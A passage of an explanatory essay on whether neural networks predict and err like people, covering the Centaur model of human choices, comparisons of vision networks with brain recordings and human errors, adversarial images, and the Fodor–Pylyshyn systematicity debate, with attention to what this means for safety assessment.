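The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a network with about 70 billion weights that Meta had trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Binz previously had to work with language models whose makers kept the code private, but in 2023 Meta began letting scientists download and modify its models (The New York Times, 2025).

The team then gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and converted the experiments by hand into a text dataset called Psych-101. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Its text contains the instructions, followed by a few lines for each round that describe the tree, the key the person pressed and the points they won.

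Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new examples. Centaur's examples were the sessions in Psych-101. The training was based only on errors in predicting people's choices of key, and ignored errors in predicting the wording of the instructions.

Adjusting all 70 billion weights would have taken a great deal of computing, so the team used a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs X by a table of weights W. The team left W as it was and added a correction built from two much thinner tables, L₁ and L₂:

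Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here Y is the layer's output and α controls the size of the correction. If a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million weights. L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so together they have only about 131,000. Across the whole network, the added weights equal 0.15% of the original number, or roughly 105 million. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

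### How the score works

For each choice, Centaur assigns a probability to every option. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the option the person chose, averaged over all choices, so a lower score is better.

Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines three times, and the model gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 to the machines the person picked. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 0.11, and their average is 0.34, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives each machine a probability of 0.5. Undoing the logarithm gives e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71, so the model typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 71%.

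The score penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the person then makes a fourth choice to which the model gave a probability of only 2%, that choice scores 3.91 and raises the average to 1.23, which is much worse than guessing.

### New people and new tasks

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur scored 0.44 (lower is better), against 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for the specialised models. These scores mean that the models typically gave probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% to the choices participants made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, though its average lead was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

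The comparison also favours Centaur because its input includes each participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust to someone who is unusually fond of repeating the last choice. Each specialised model had a single set of parameters for everybody and couldn't make this adjustment.

Predicting one choice at a time is easier than playing a whole game, because the model is given the person's actual earlier choices. So the team also let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back in. In a game with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, a game about spaceships searching for treasure, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, while others plan using a mental model of how the game works. Separate runs of Centaur showed a similar mix of strategies.

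Centaur also simulated participants who had to predict another player's moves in economic games. Like the original participants, it predicted human players well (64% correct) and artificial agents badly (35%). The 64% comes from this one test, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* later presented it as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of experiments.

Other tests used experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain. One retold the two-step task as a story about magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model. Another, called Maggie's farm, added a third option to the slot-machine game. Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from guessing evenly among three options. Much of this margin arose because the specialised model still used parameters fitted to the two-option game. Psych-101 also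 includes games with more than three options, so the change was fairly mild for Centaur.

The team tested Centaur in an entirely new domain with logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, so fine-tuning on tasks about slot machines and gardens helped even here, which is rather surprising. But a score of 1.65 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of only 19% to the answer a person gave, so it was still a poor guide to individual answers. The team also reports good results on six other experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

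The team then compared Centaur's internal activity with fMRI scans, which track blood flow as a sign of brain activity, from 94 people playing versions of the two-step task. For each brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the scans from Centaur's activity, and tested it on scans they had held back. Centaur's activity predicted the scans consistently better than Llama's and much better than a conventional cognitive model's. In scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences, the advantage over Llama was barely significant (p = 0.045) and did not appear in any single layer alone.

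### Prediction and explanation

The team claimed less in the published paper than in the preprint. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), claimed the first true unified model of human cognition. The published version describes a model that predicts behaviour in any domain as an important step towards a unified theory, and leaves the theory itself to future research. The title of Helmholtz Munich's announcement, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, still reflects the earlier ambition.

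Orr and colleagues think even the modest version is mistaken. They argue that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms, and that Centaur proposes none, so it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They add that a real theory rules out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur would learn that pattern as readily as the true one if it were in the data.

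The test with the artificial agent doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' criticism, which is about what the same method would learn from other data. Centaur did badly at predicting non-human players, but that result shows what it learned from human data. Nothing in the test suggests that the method would fail to learn inhuman patterns if trained on them.

Binz and colleagues have a better reply in their case study of how prediction can help produce explanations. People in one experiment chose between two products, each with ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The team asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to describe what the participants were doing. It suggested that they counted positive ratings and, when the products tied, followed the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but worse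 than Centaur. (Its score on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, was 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5.)

The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. In each, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a more reliable expert. So the team replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is easy to understand.

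This shows that a purely predictive model can help researchers find explanations. The explanation here is the new formula rather than Centaur, since researchers would trust the formula even if they deleted Centaur. This difference matters for safety because an engineer with the formula can work out what people will do when the most reliable expert disagrees with the other three, even in untested cases. If the engineer has only Centaur, they have to run it and hope that the new case is similar enough to the old ones.

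Orr and colleagues also object that the team never gave the text versions of the experiments to people. In a go/no-go task, for example, participants see signals in quick succession and must press a key for some but not others. Psych-101 contains about 150,000 such trials from 463 people, but Centaur reads a description of each trial, with no signal to see and no time pressure. Many human slips in that task, as in driving, come from seeing and acting quickly. Centaur can learn how often people slip in the task without facing the conditions that cause those slips.

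### Same choices, different mechanisms

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against what they call the ascription fallacy, which is concluding that a machine works like a person because it performs like one. They argue that Centaur makes this mistake easy because it was trained only to match human choices, so good agreement was to be expected however it worked internally.

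Other language models were given documents about the structure of the two-step task but weren't fine-tuned on it. Some of them fitted human choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the fine-tuning also agreed closely with the brain scans.

This result comes from one game, and a difference that isn't significant may still be real. But if several systems with different training fit the same choices equally well, we can't tell from the fit which of them, if any, works as people do. The brain scan evidence has the same weakness. A linear formula can succeed whenever the network and the brain both keep track of the same facts, such as which spaceship just led to a reward, even if they use those facts differently. None of this proves Centaur's mechanisms are unlike ours.

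Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, has more direct evidence that Centaur differs from people. People can commonly hold about seven digits in short-term memory, but Centaur recalled up to 256 when Bowers and his colleagues tested it, according to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). The team could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations.

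The reaction times are surprising because Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty tracks how long people take to respond. People usually take longer over choices they find hard, and across nearly four million response times, Centaur's uncertainty explained more of the variation than the specialised models' uncertainty did. So Centaur follows human timing in experiments like those it learned from, but it has no internal limit that would keep its behaviour humanlike in other settings.

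Such limits cause many human errors. A pilot, for example, may forget part of a long clearance from air traffic control. A system that can repeat 256 digits probably won't, which would make it safer than the pilot in that respect, but we couldn't use records of human accidents to predict what errors it would make instead.

### Removing the instructions

Several groups have altered Centaur's input to find out what its predictions depend on. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it beat the specialised models even when its input included only the person's past choices and nothing about the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the past choices were removed. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use these habits to improve its predictions without any information about the task.

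Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had fitted people's choices best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

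The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it looks. The order came before a record of the person pressing various keys, so anyone predicting the next choice would conclude that the person was ignoring the order. Centaur was trained to predict people, not to obey instructions. Deleting the instructions doesn't remove the task either, because the record still describes each tree and the points it earned, and an intelligent reader could work out most of the rules from that.

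The result with choices alone is harder to dismiss. It may partly reflect Centaur's ability to adjust to each participant, which the specialised models lacked, but it still shows that a model can beat them without understanding the task. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it used the instructions to some extent. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the broader programme was "not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted. The Centaur team had not responded to the magazine's questions by publication.

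Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur has about 7,000 weights for every choice in Psych-101, which raises another suspicion, that it memorised its data. But fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and added only about ten new ones per choice, and memory of particular people can't explain good predictions for people who weren't in its training data. Centaur could still have learned quirks of the 160 experiments that would not carry over to others.

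### What smaller models have shown

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion about shortcuts on a larger scale. They trained fourteen models on Psych-101, the largest a fifth of Centaur's size, and altered the text of 27 experiments for eight of them. For each alteration they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

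R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing evenly. With two options, an original score of 0.44 and an altered score of 0.48, R is (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44), or about 0.84.

On average, the models kept 0.84 of their advantage without instructions, which agrees with Liu and Ding's result. But when Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only past choices and a minimal instruction left, it fell to −0.26. They conclude that the models mostly use what participants saw and were told, and that Xie and Zhu's result holds for two of the tasks in that study but not in general.

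A predictor that loses information can still score R = 0 by giving every option equal probability, so scores below zero mean that the models made confident wrong predictions from the altered text. Part of the drop therefore comes from their poor handling of unfamiliar text, and it probably overstates how much they had relied on the missing details. Still, the score of a model that used only past choices shouldn't have dropped so far. The models tested were also smaller than Centaur, so the result applies to Centaur only by analogy.

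In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine published studies in which programmers read code and, for example, predicted its output or rated its readability. Centaur came closer to the spread of human answers than Llama did. It also gained more than Llama from information about the task and depended less on earlier answers. One would expect the opposite if fine-tuning had taught Centaur mainly to exploit habits.

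Model size made little difference on familiar experiments. In Oh and Gobet's study, models with three to eight billion weights matched a reproduction of Centaur, as did a model with 0.6 billion weights when it was given larger corrections. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the study's best model without fine-tuning on these experiments, but only three did so on eighteen experiments from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the familiar experiments and between 0.79 and 1.03 on the new ones, where larger models did better.

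Oh and Gobet therefore recommend such models for the limited purpose of estimating how predictable people are in a given kind of experiment, so that psychologists know how much a theory has left to explain. They don't regard the models as theories. Other groups have since trained the same kind of model on a broader range of data, including social surveys and social media posts.

### Average scores and rare errors

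Centaur is good evidence that a neural network can behave like people on ordinary laboratory choices. To use that similarity in a safety argument, an inspector would need to know whether it extends to cases where people fail dangerously, and an average score is a poor way to find out.

Suppose operators press the wrong button once in every thousand decisions. One model gives the wrong button the correct probability of 0.001, and another gives it 0.0001, which understates the danger tenfold. Their average scores are about 0.0079 and 0.0093. The difference of 0.0014 is roughly a hundredth of Centaur's lead over the specialised models, so a model could be badly wrong about the errors that matter most and still have a much better average score. Most choices in Psych-101 aren't errors of this kind. Someone who tries the less profitable slot machine may lose a few points, but may just be exploring.

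Psych-101 covers mainly learning and decision-making in experiments that can be expressed as text, mostly with Western populations. None of its main categories concerns people who have been awake all night or think they are about to crash. Binz and colleagues acknowledge the population bias, the restriction to text and the lack of data on individual differences, and want to broaden the dataset. Oh and Gobet add that nobody has tested whether these models extrapolate to conditions with more extreme outcomes than any in Psych-101. Their results on new experiments suggest that the models' resemblance to human behaviour weakens even in conditions far less extreme than emergencies.

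Centaur's results are also not evidence about the language models that companies sell. Developers train those models further, for example to make them helpful assistants, and a 2026 study by Binz's group, which Oh and Gobet cite, found that such training makes language models behave less like people.

A more relevant test would score a model only on the errors people make under a particular strain. To observe a hundred errors that occur once in a thousand decisions, researchers need about 100,000 decisions made under that strain. They could collect that many from tired volunteers in a simulator. Collecting them from real emergencies in the air or on the road would be very hard, because nobody can assign people to an emergency.

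## Image recognition: do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Errors are easier to study in vision than they were in the Centaur work. Researchers can blur or distort a picture until people misname it, then check whether a network misnames the same picture. They can also record brain activity while an animal or a person looks at it. Image recognition matters for safety because drivers and pilots have to notice a cyclist or a runway before they can decide what to do.

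### Predicting the visual cortex

The best evidence that networks compute as brains do comes from monkeys, whose visual system is similar to ours. Signals from the eye pass through brain areas V1, V2 and V4 in turn to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where many neurons respond to whole objects. In work published around 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed monkeys and networks the same pictures and used the activity of the networks' units to predict that of the monkeys' neurons. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, reports that such predictions were more accurate than any earlier method's, and that networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons better. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) found that the newest networks separated objects into categories as well as IT cortex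 did.

Engineers had trained these networks to name what was in a photograph, without using brain recordings. If a network comes to resemble IT cortex just by learning to recognise objects, perhaps every good solution to that problem resembles the brain's. If that is right, networks should become more like brains as they get better at recognising objects.

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, wanted to test models on many experiments at once, and used their public benchmark, Brain-Score, as the example. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe how it works for V4 and IT. Monkeys looked at 2,560 images while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The calculation has four steps:

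1. Show the network the same images and note the activity of the units in one layer.
2. For each recording site, use 90% of the images to find the weighted sum of those activities that comes closest to the site's responses.
3. Use that sum to predict the responses to the other 10%, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Repeat this ten times.
4. Divide the result by the highest score the data allow.

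The last step is necessary because neurons never respond exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them perfectly. If the noise limits the correlation to 0.8 and a network reaches 0.48, its score is 0.6.

### Whether better networks still fit better

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, for several years, networks that classified images more accurately also better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. This trend lasted until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best networks then explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Since then, more accurate networks have predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network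 that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted them no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

One explanation is that accurate networks rely on features that people ignore. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of a picture that identify the object, then compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The match was worse in the most accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks, so higher accuracy alone no longer makes networks more like people. Training networks to rely on the parts people marked reversed this decline and also improved their fit to inferotemporal (IT) cortex.

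Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch to separate the effects of size, design and data. They measured behaviour as well as neurons, by comparing the networks' confusions between objects with those of primates on 240 images. If C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves they fitted are

fit to the brain = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

fit to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06).

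In both, the last term shrinks towards zero as C grows. The fit to the brain therefore levels off at 0.48, while the fit to behaviour keeps rising towards a perfect score of 1. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that larger versions of current networks might be enough to match human object recognition, but their formula makes this look very remote. It gives a behaviour score of about 0.47 at 10²⁰ operations, and a score of 0.9 would take about 10³², a trillion times as many.

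*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) is more favourable to large networks. Larger versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, predicted activity in the higher visual areas of human brains better than smaller versions did. Training on photographs of everyday human surroundings also gave better predictions than training on satellite images or pictures of cells.

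Another problem in the newest results is that the scores hardly distinguish one network from another. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposed judging a network's fit against how well one individual's brain predicts another's. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) applied this standard to scans of the human visual cortex. With linear prediction, the best networks met or exceeded the standard in almost every region, but networks of very different kinds did about equally well. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) had found the same in monkeys, where scores for the visual areas V2, V4 and IT had a standard deviation below 0.03 across very different designs.

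A table in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) includes two networks with similar scores for the inferior temporal cortex (IT) but quite different scores for behaviour. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of research, scored 0.589 for IT and 0.245 for behaviour. The much more accurate DenseNet-169 scored 0.606 and 0.378.

### Error consistency

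Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people and networks one picture at a time. They called their measure error consistency, and it shows how far two observers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on a picture if both name it correctly or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so we expect them to agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, then

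κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17.

Two observers each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 pictures. They share 25 of these errors, compared with the 10 we would expect by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they shared all 100.

Small tests can't reliably measure whether networks and people make the same mistakes. With only 100 pictures, unrelated observers would often agree on 85% of them by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this uncertainty, which affects much of the published work.

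Geirhos and colleagues' most revealing pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. AlexNet, which is several years older, scored slightly higher, at 0.080. CORnet-S was modelled on the brain and led the Brain-Score benchmark at the time, but it scored 0.066.

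The networks agreed with one another much more than people did. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 on these pictures, and two networks with quite different designs reached 0.793 on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. Two systems that use the same strategy should make similar errors, but similar errors wouldn't prove that they use the same strategy, just as similar choices didn't prove it for Centaur. A low κ is therefore stronger evidence that two systems compute differently than a high κ is that they compute alike.

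### Newer networks

Later networks agree more closely with people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives agreement scores for 17 experiments with distorted or unusual pictures. People average 0.43 with each other. OpenCLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions, scores 0.28 with people, and Imagen, an image generator that can also classify pictures, scores 0.31.

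Wolff and colleagues then raised OpenCLIP's score to 0.37 by blurring the pictures it was given. They explain that people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to pick up much fine detail, whereas the network normally receives every pixel. Some of the difference in errors therefore came from the information people and the network received, not from how they processed it. The blurring also reduced the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's.

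The resemblance also depends on how distorted the picture is. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people on distortions grouped by how much they reduced human accuracy. When a mild distortion made both a person and a network fail, several networks gave the same wrong answer nearly as often as a second person would. But under heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between people and convolutional networks, an older design that includes ResNet-50, fell almost to zero, even though people could still recognise some of the pictures. No network came close to the level of agreement between people across the whole range of difficulty. *LAION-C* (2025), which used new distortions, found error consistency between people and networks of 0.15 to 0.45.

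People and networks that make similar errors in tested cases may not do so in untested ones. An inspector might find that people and a convolutional network make similar errors in light rain, but would be wrong to expect the same in a storm.

The highest values so far come from commercial models that handle both text and images. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 networks on 80 black silhouettes for which ten people's answers were already public. Thirty-four networks were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other. The table shows five networks that each named 62 or 63 of the silhouettes correctly.

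| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 79% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.39 |
| SigLIP2 | 79% | 0.30 |

With only 80 pictures, the smaller differences may be noise. Still, Opus 4.6 agreed with the group about as well as the group's most typical members did, which no network had come near in 2020. The result didn't carry over to Opus 4.7, which scored 0.33, or to other tasks. Asked to pick the odd one out of three objects, Opus 4.6 agreed with people only 40% of the time, barely more than the 39% it could have got by always choosing the same position.

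### Pictures altered to fool networks

Distortions such as blur make pictures harder for both people and networks to recognise. Researchers can also create adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool a network while looking almost unchanged to a person. An algorithm keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase its error, much like training in reverse.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) why tiny changes to a picture can be enough to change a network's answer. Suppose a single unit takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values between 0 and 1. Its weights have an average size of 0.01, and its weighted sum is −6, so a sigmoid gives a 0.2% chance of "cat". If every value changes by 2/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards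 where it is negative, each change adds very little to the sum, but together they add 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8. The sum becomes 5.8, and the chance of "cat" rises to 99.7%. Real networks have many layers, but similar changes work on them too.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, showed that changes to physical objects can also fool a network. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their road-sign network read it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. A human driver would still have recognised the stop sign. The network was a research model, not one from a commercial car.

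Image alterations designed to fool neural networks can also mislead people who see the picture only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, then showed each picture to volunteers for about 70 milliseconds. The 38 volunteers had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. They made more errors when the alteration pointed to the wrong answer than when the same alteration was upside down, so the cause wasn't just a loss of picture quality. In another test, the picture showed neither option, and the volunteers chose the one the alteration pointed to more often than chance would predict.

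In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two copies of one picture, such as a vase, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the "cat" copy reliably more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

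These experiments suggest that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle patterns, but the effect is much stronger in networks. The alteration makes a network classify the picture as a cat with high confidence, while a person who picks the "cat" copy still knows that both pictures show a vase. The size of the effect matters much more than its existence to an engineer who wants to know whether a car will stop at a sign.

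### The dispute over what the predictions show

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues broadly challenged the evidence from brain predictions in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). They argue that a network can predict brain activity well by using features that people don't use. In ordinary photographs, things with a cat's outline also have fur. If a neuron responds to the outline and a network's unit responds to the fur, both will be active for the same pictures, and a weighted sum of the network's units will predict the neuron very well. The prediction fails only when someone separates the two features, for example by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin.

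Bowers and his colleagues therefore want researchers to run controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do, instead of competing for the best score on photographs. They also claim that networks explain almost none of what psychologists have learned from such experiments.

The journal published replies from many of the people who build these models. In *Let's move forward* (2023), James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues object that the critics offer no better model. They want the critics to add their experiments to a public platform such as Brain-Score, where every model would be tested on them. Tal Golan and colleagues argue that the failure of one network counts against that network only, and helps researchers build the next (*Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*, 2023). In *Neither hype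 nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos accept many of the limitations but point out how quickly networks change. They think a good model should both predict and explain.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) reversed the usual test by using monkeys' IT neurons to predict network units. The neurons predicted the units much less well than the units predicted the neurons, which suggests that the networks also respond to things that IT cortex doesn't. One would expect this if Bowers and his colleagues are right.

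However, controlled tests have shown that networks can improve, as Golan and colleagues expected. When a picture's shape and texture conflict, and the answer matches one of the two, people choose the shape 96% of the time. According to Wolff and colleagues, OpenCLIP does so 60% of the time, or 96% once they blur the pictures, and Imagen does so 99% of the time. But Imagen still shares far fewer errors with people than people share with each other, so favouring shape as people do wasn't enough to make it err as they do.

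Scientists can reasonably treat a failed network as a step towards a better one. But someone deciding whether to approve a network for a car has to judge the current version, because that is the one the car will use. They need to know which features it relies on, and they can't learn that from a high score for predicting brain activity.

### Different errors on the road

The five networks in the silhouette test had similar accuracy, but some failed mostly where people fail and others often failed elsewhere. This difference matters because we have designed roads and procedures around human mistakes. A stop sign has a unique shape, so drivers can recognise it even when snow covers the word. Cyclists wear reflective clothing because drivers overlook them in the dark. Air traffic controllers have pilots read instructions back because people mishear numbers. None of these measures was designed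 for a network that recognises objects well in the dark but misreads a sign with stickers on it.

Other road users also rely on knowing what drivers can see. Suppose two networks each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. One misses people in thick fog, when pedestrians expect drivers to have trouble seeing them. The other misses people in unusual clothes on a clear day, and they may step into the road because they assume any driver would have seen them. The second network is probably more dangerous, although the two are equally accurate.

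In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) start from the view that society accepts the perception of a mature, unimpaired person as good enough for driving. They argue that networks can't fully match this perception by learning what things look like, because riding, rather than appearance, makes someone a cyclist. In their example, a network sees a person pushing a bicycle and gives "cyclist" a probability of 55%, "pedestrian" 40% and "car" 5%. Choosing the most likely label would be a mistake, so they propose that the car should act in a way that is safe for both cyclists and pedestrians, which have a combined probability of 95%.

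This is safe at least 95% of the time if such an action exists and the probabilities are accurate. But adversarial images can make a network confident and wrong, and the right answer may then be missing from the car's options. Salay and Czarnecki would also add a slower reasoning system to handle unusual cases, though it couldn't help when something suddenly appears in front of the car.

Engineers need not aim for the highest possible κ. Wolff and colleagues calculated that as accuracy on their pictures approaches 100%, the highest possible error consistency with people falls to zero, because a system that makes no errors can't share ours, yet we would want such a system in a car. For a network that makes errors, a more useful test is how often it fails to recognise something that a competent driver would have recognised.

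Different errors can even be an advantage when two observers check each other. Take two observers who are each right 90% of the time. From the formula for κ, the proportion of pictures that both get wrong is

0.01 + 0.09κ.

Using the values for pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, two people would both fail on about 4.0% of pictures, and CORnet-S and ResNet-50 on about 7.4%. A person and ResNet-50 would both fail on only 1.6%. These figures rely on invented accuracies, and pairing helps only if someone can tell which is right when the two disagree. But the differences that prevent us from applying the human record to a network may also make the network a better partner for a human driver than a second human.

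## New combinations of known parts: a dispute since 1988

A driver who recognises every object still has to work out how the objects relate. A van reversing towards a cyclist calls for a different response from a cyclist riding towards a parked van. People can often handle a scene like this the first time they see it, because they know the parts and can tell how they fit together. Cognitive scientists have argued since 1988 about whether neural networks can do the same. Centaur's success with a familiar game retold as a story about magic carpets doesn't settle the dispute, because the story replaced the parts but kept their arrangement.

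### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), pointed out that no native speaker can understand "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and believed it applied to thoughts as well as sentences. They contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, where a tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

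Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The same is true of so many other thoughts that it can't be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbols explain it. If the first thought consists of separate symbols for John, loving and the girl, a mind that can build it has everything it needs to build the second.
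4. Networks in general don't explain it. A network can respond correctly to one sentence without having separate parts that it could rearrange into the other. If it handles both, that is an accident of its training.
5. Engineers can build a network that stores and rearranges symbols. But then the symbols explain the ability, and the network is only the hardware they run on.
6. Therefore the mind is a symbol system, even if the brain that runs it is a network.

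The dispute depends largely on what each theory allows by default. One could design a symbol system that can represent John loving someone but not someone loving John. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede this but point out that the designer would have to add a special restriction to create the gap. A network needs extra work to prevent such gaps.

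### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, one of the leading connectionists, accepted that networks aren't automatically systematic. But he rejected the conclusion and proposed a kind of network that would be systematic.

Networks represent things as lists of numbers, called vectors. Suppose the vector for John is (1, 2) and the vector for the girl is (3, 1). If a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" both come to (4, 3) plus the vector for "loves", so the sum doesn't show who loves whom.

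Smolensky solved this by giving each role a vector too, say (1, 0) for the one who loves and (0, 1) for the one who is loved. To put John in a role, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a table called a tensor product. It does the same for the girl and adds the two tables. For "John loves the girl", the rows of the result are (1, 3) and (2, 1). For "the girl loves John", they are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The first column always shows who loves and the second who is loved. With less convenient role vectors, the numbers get mixed, but a simple calculation still recovers them exactly as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

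Any person can go into either role, so a network that represents sentences this way can represent both of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that Smolensky had merely built the symbol system mentioned in step 5. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the original argument depended on connectionists doing without structured representations, when many were already trying to build them into their networks.

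This part of the dispute is largely about what should count as a connectionist explanation. Someone deciding whether to rely on a network can leave that question open, but needs to know whether training produces anything like Smolensky's structure when nobody has designed it in.

### SCAN

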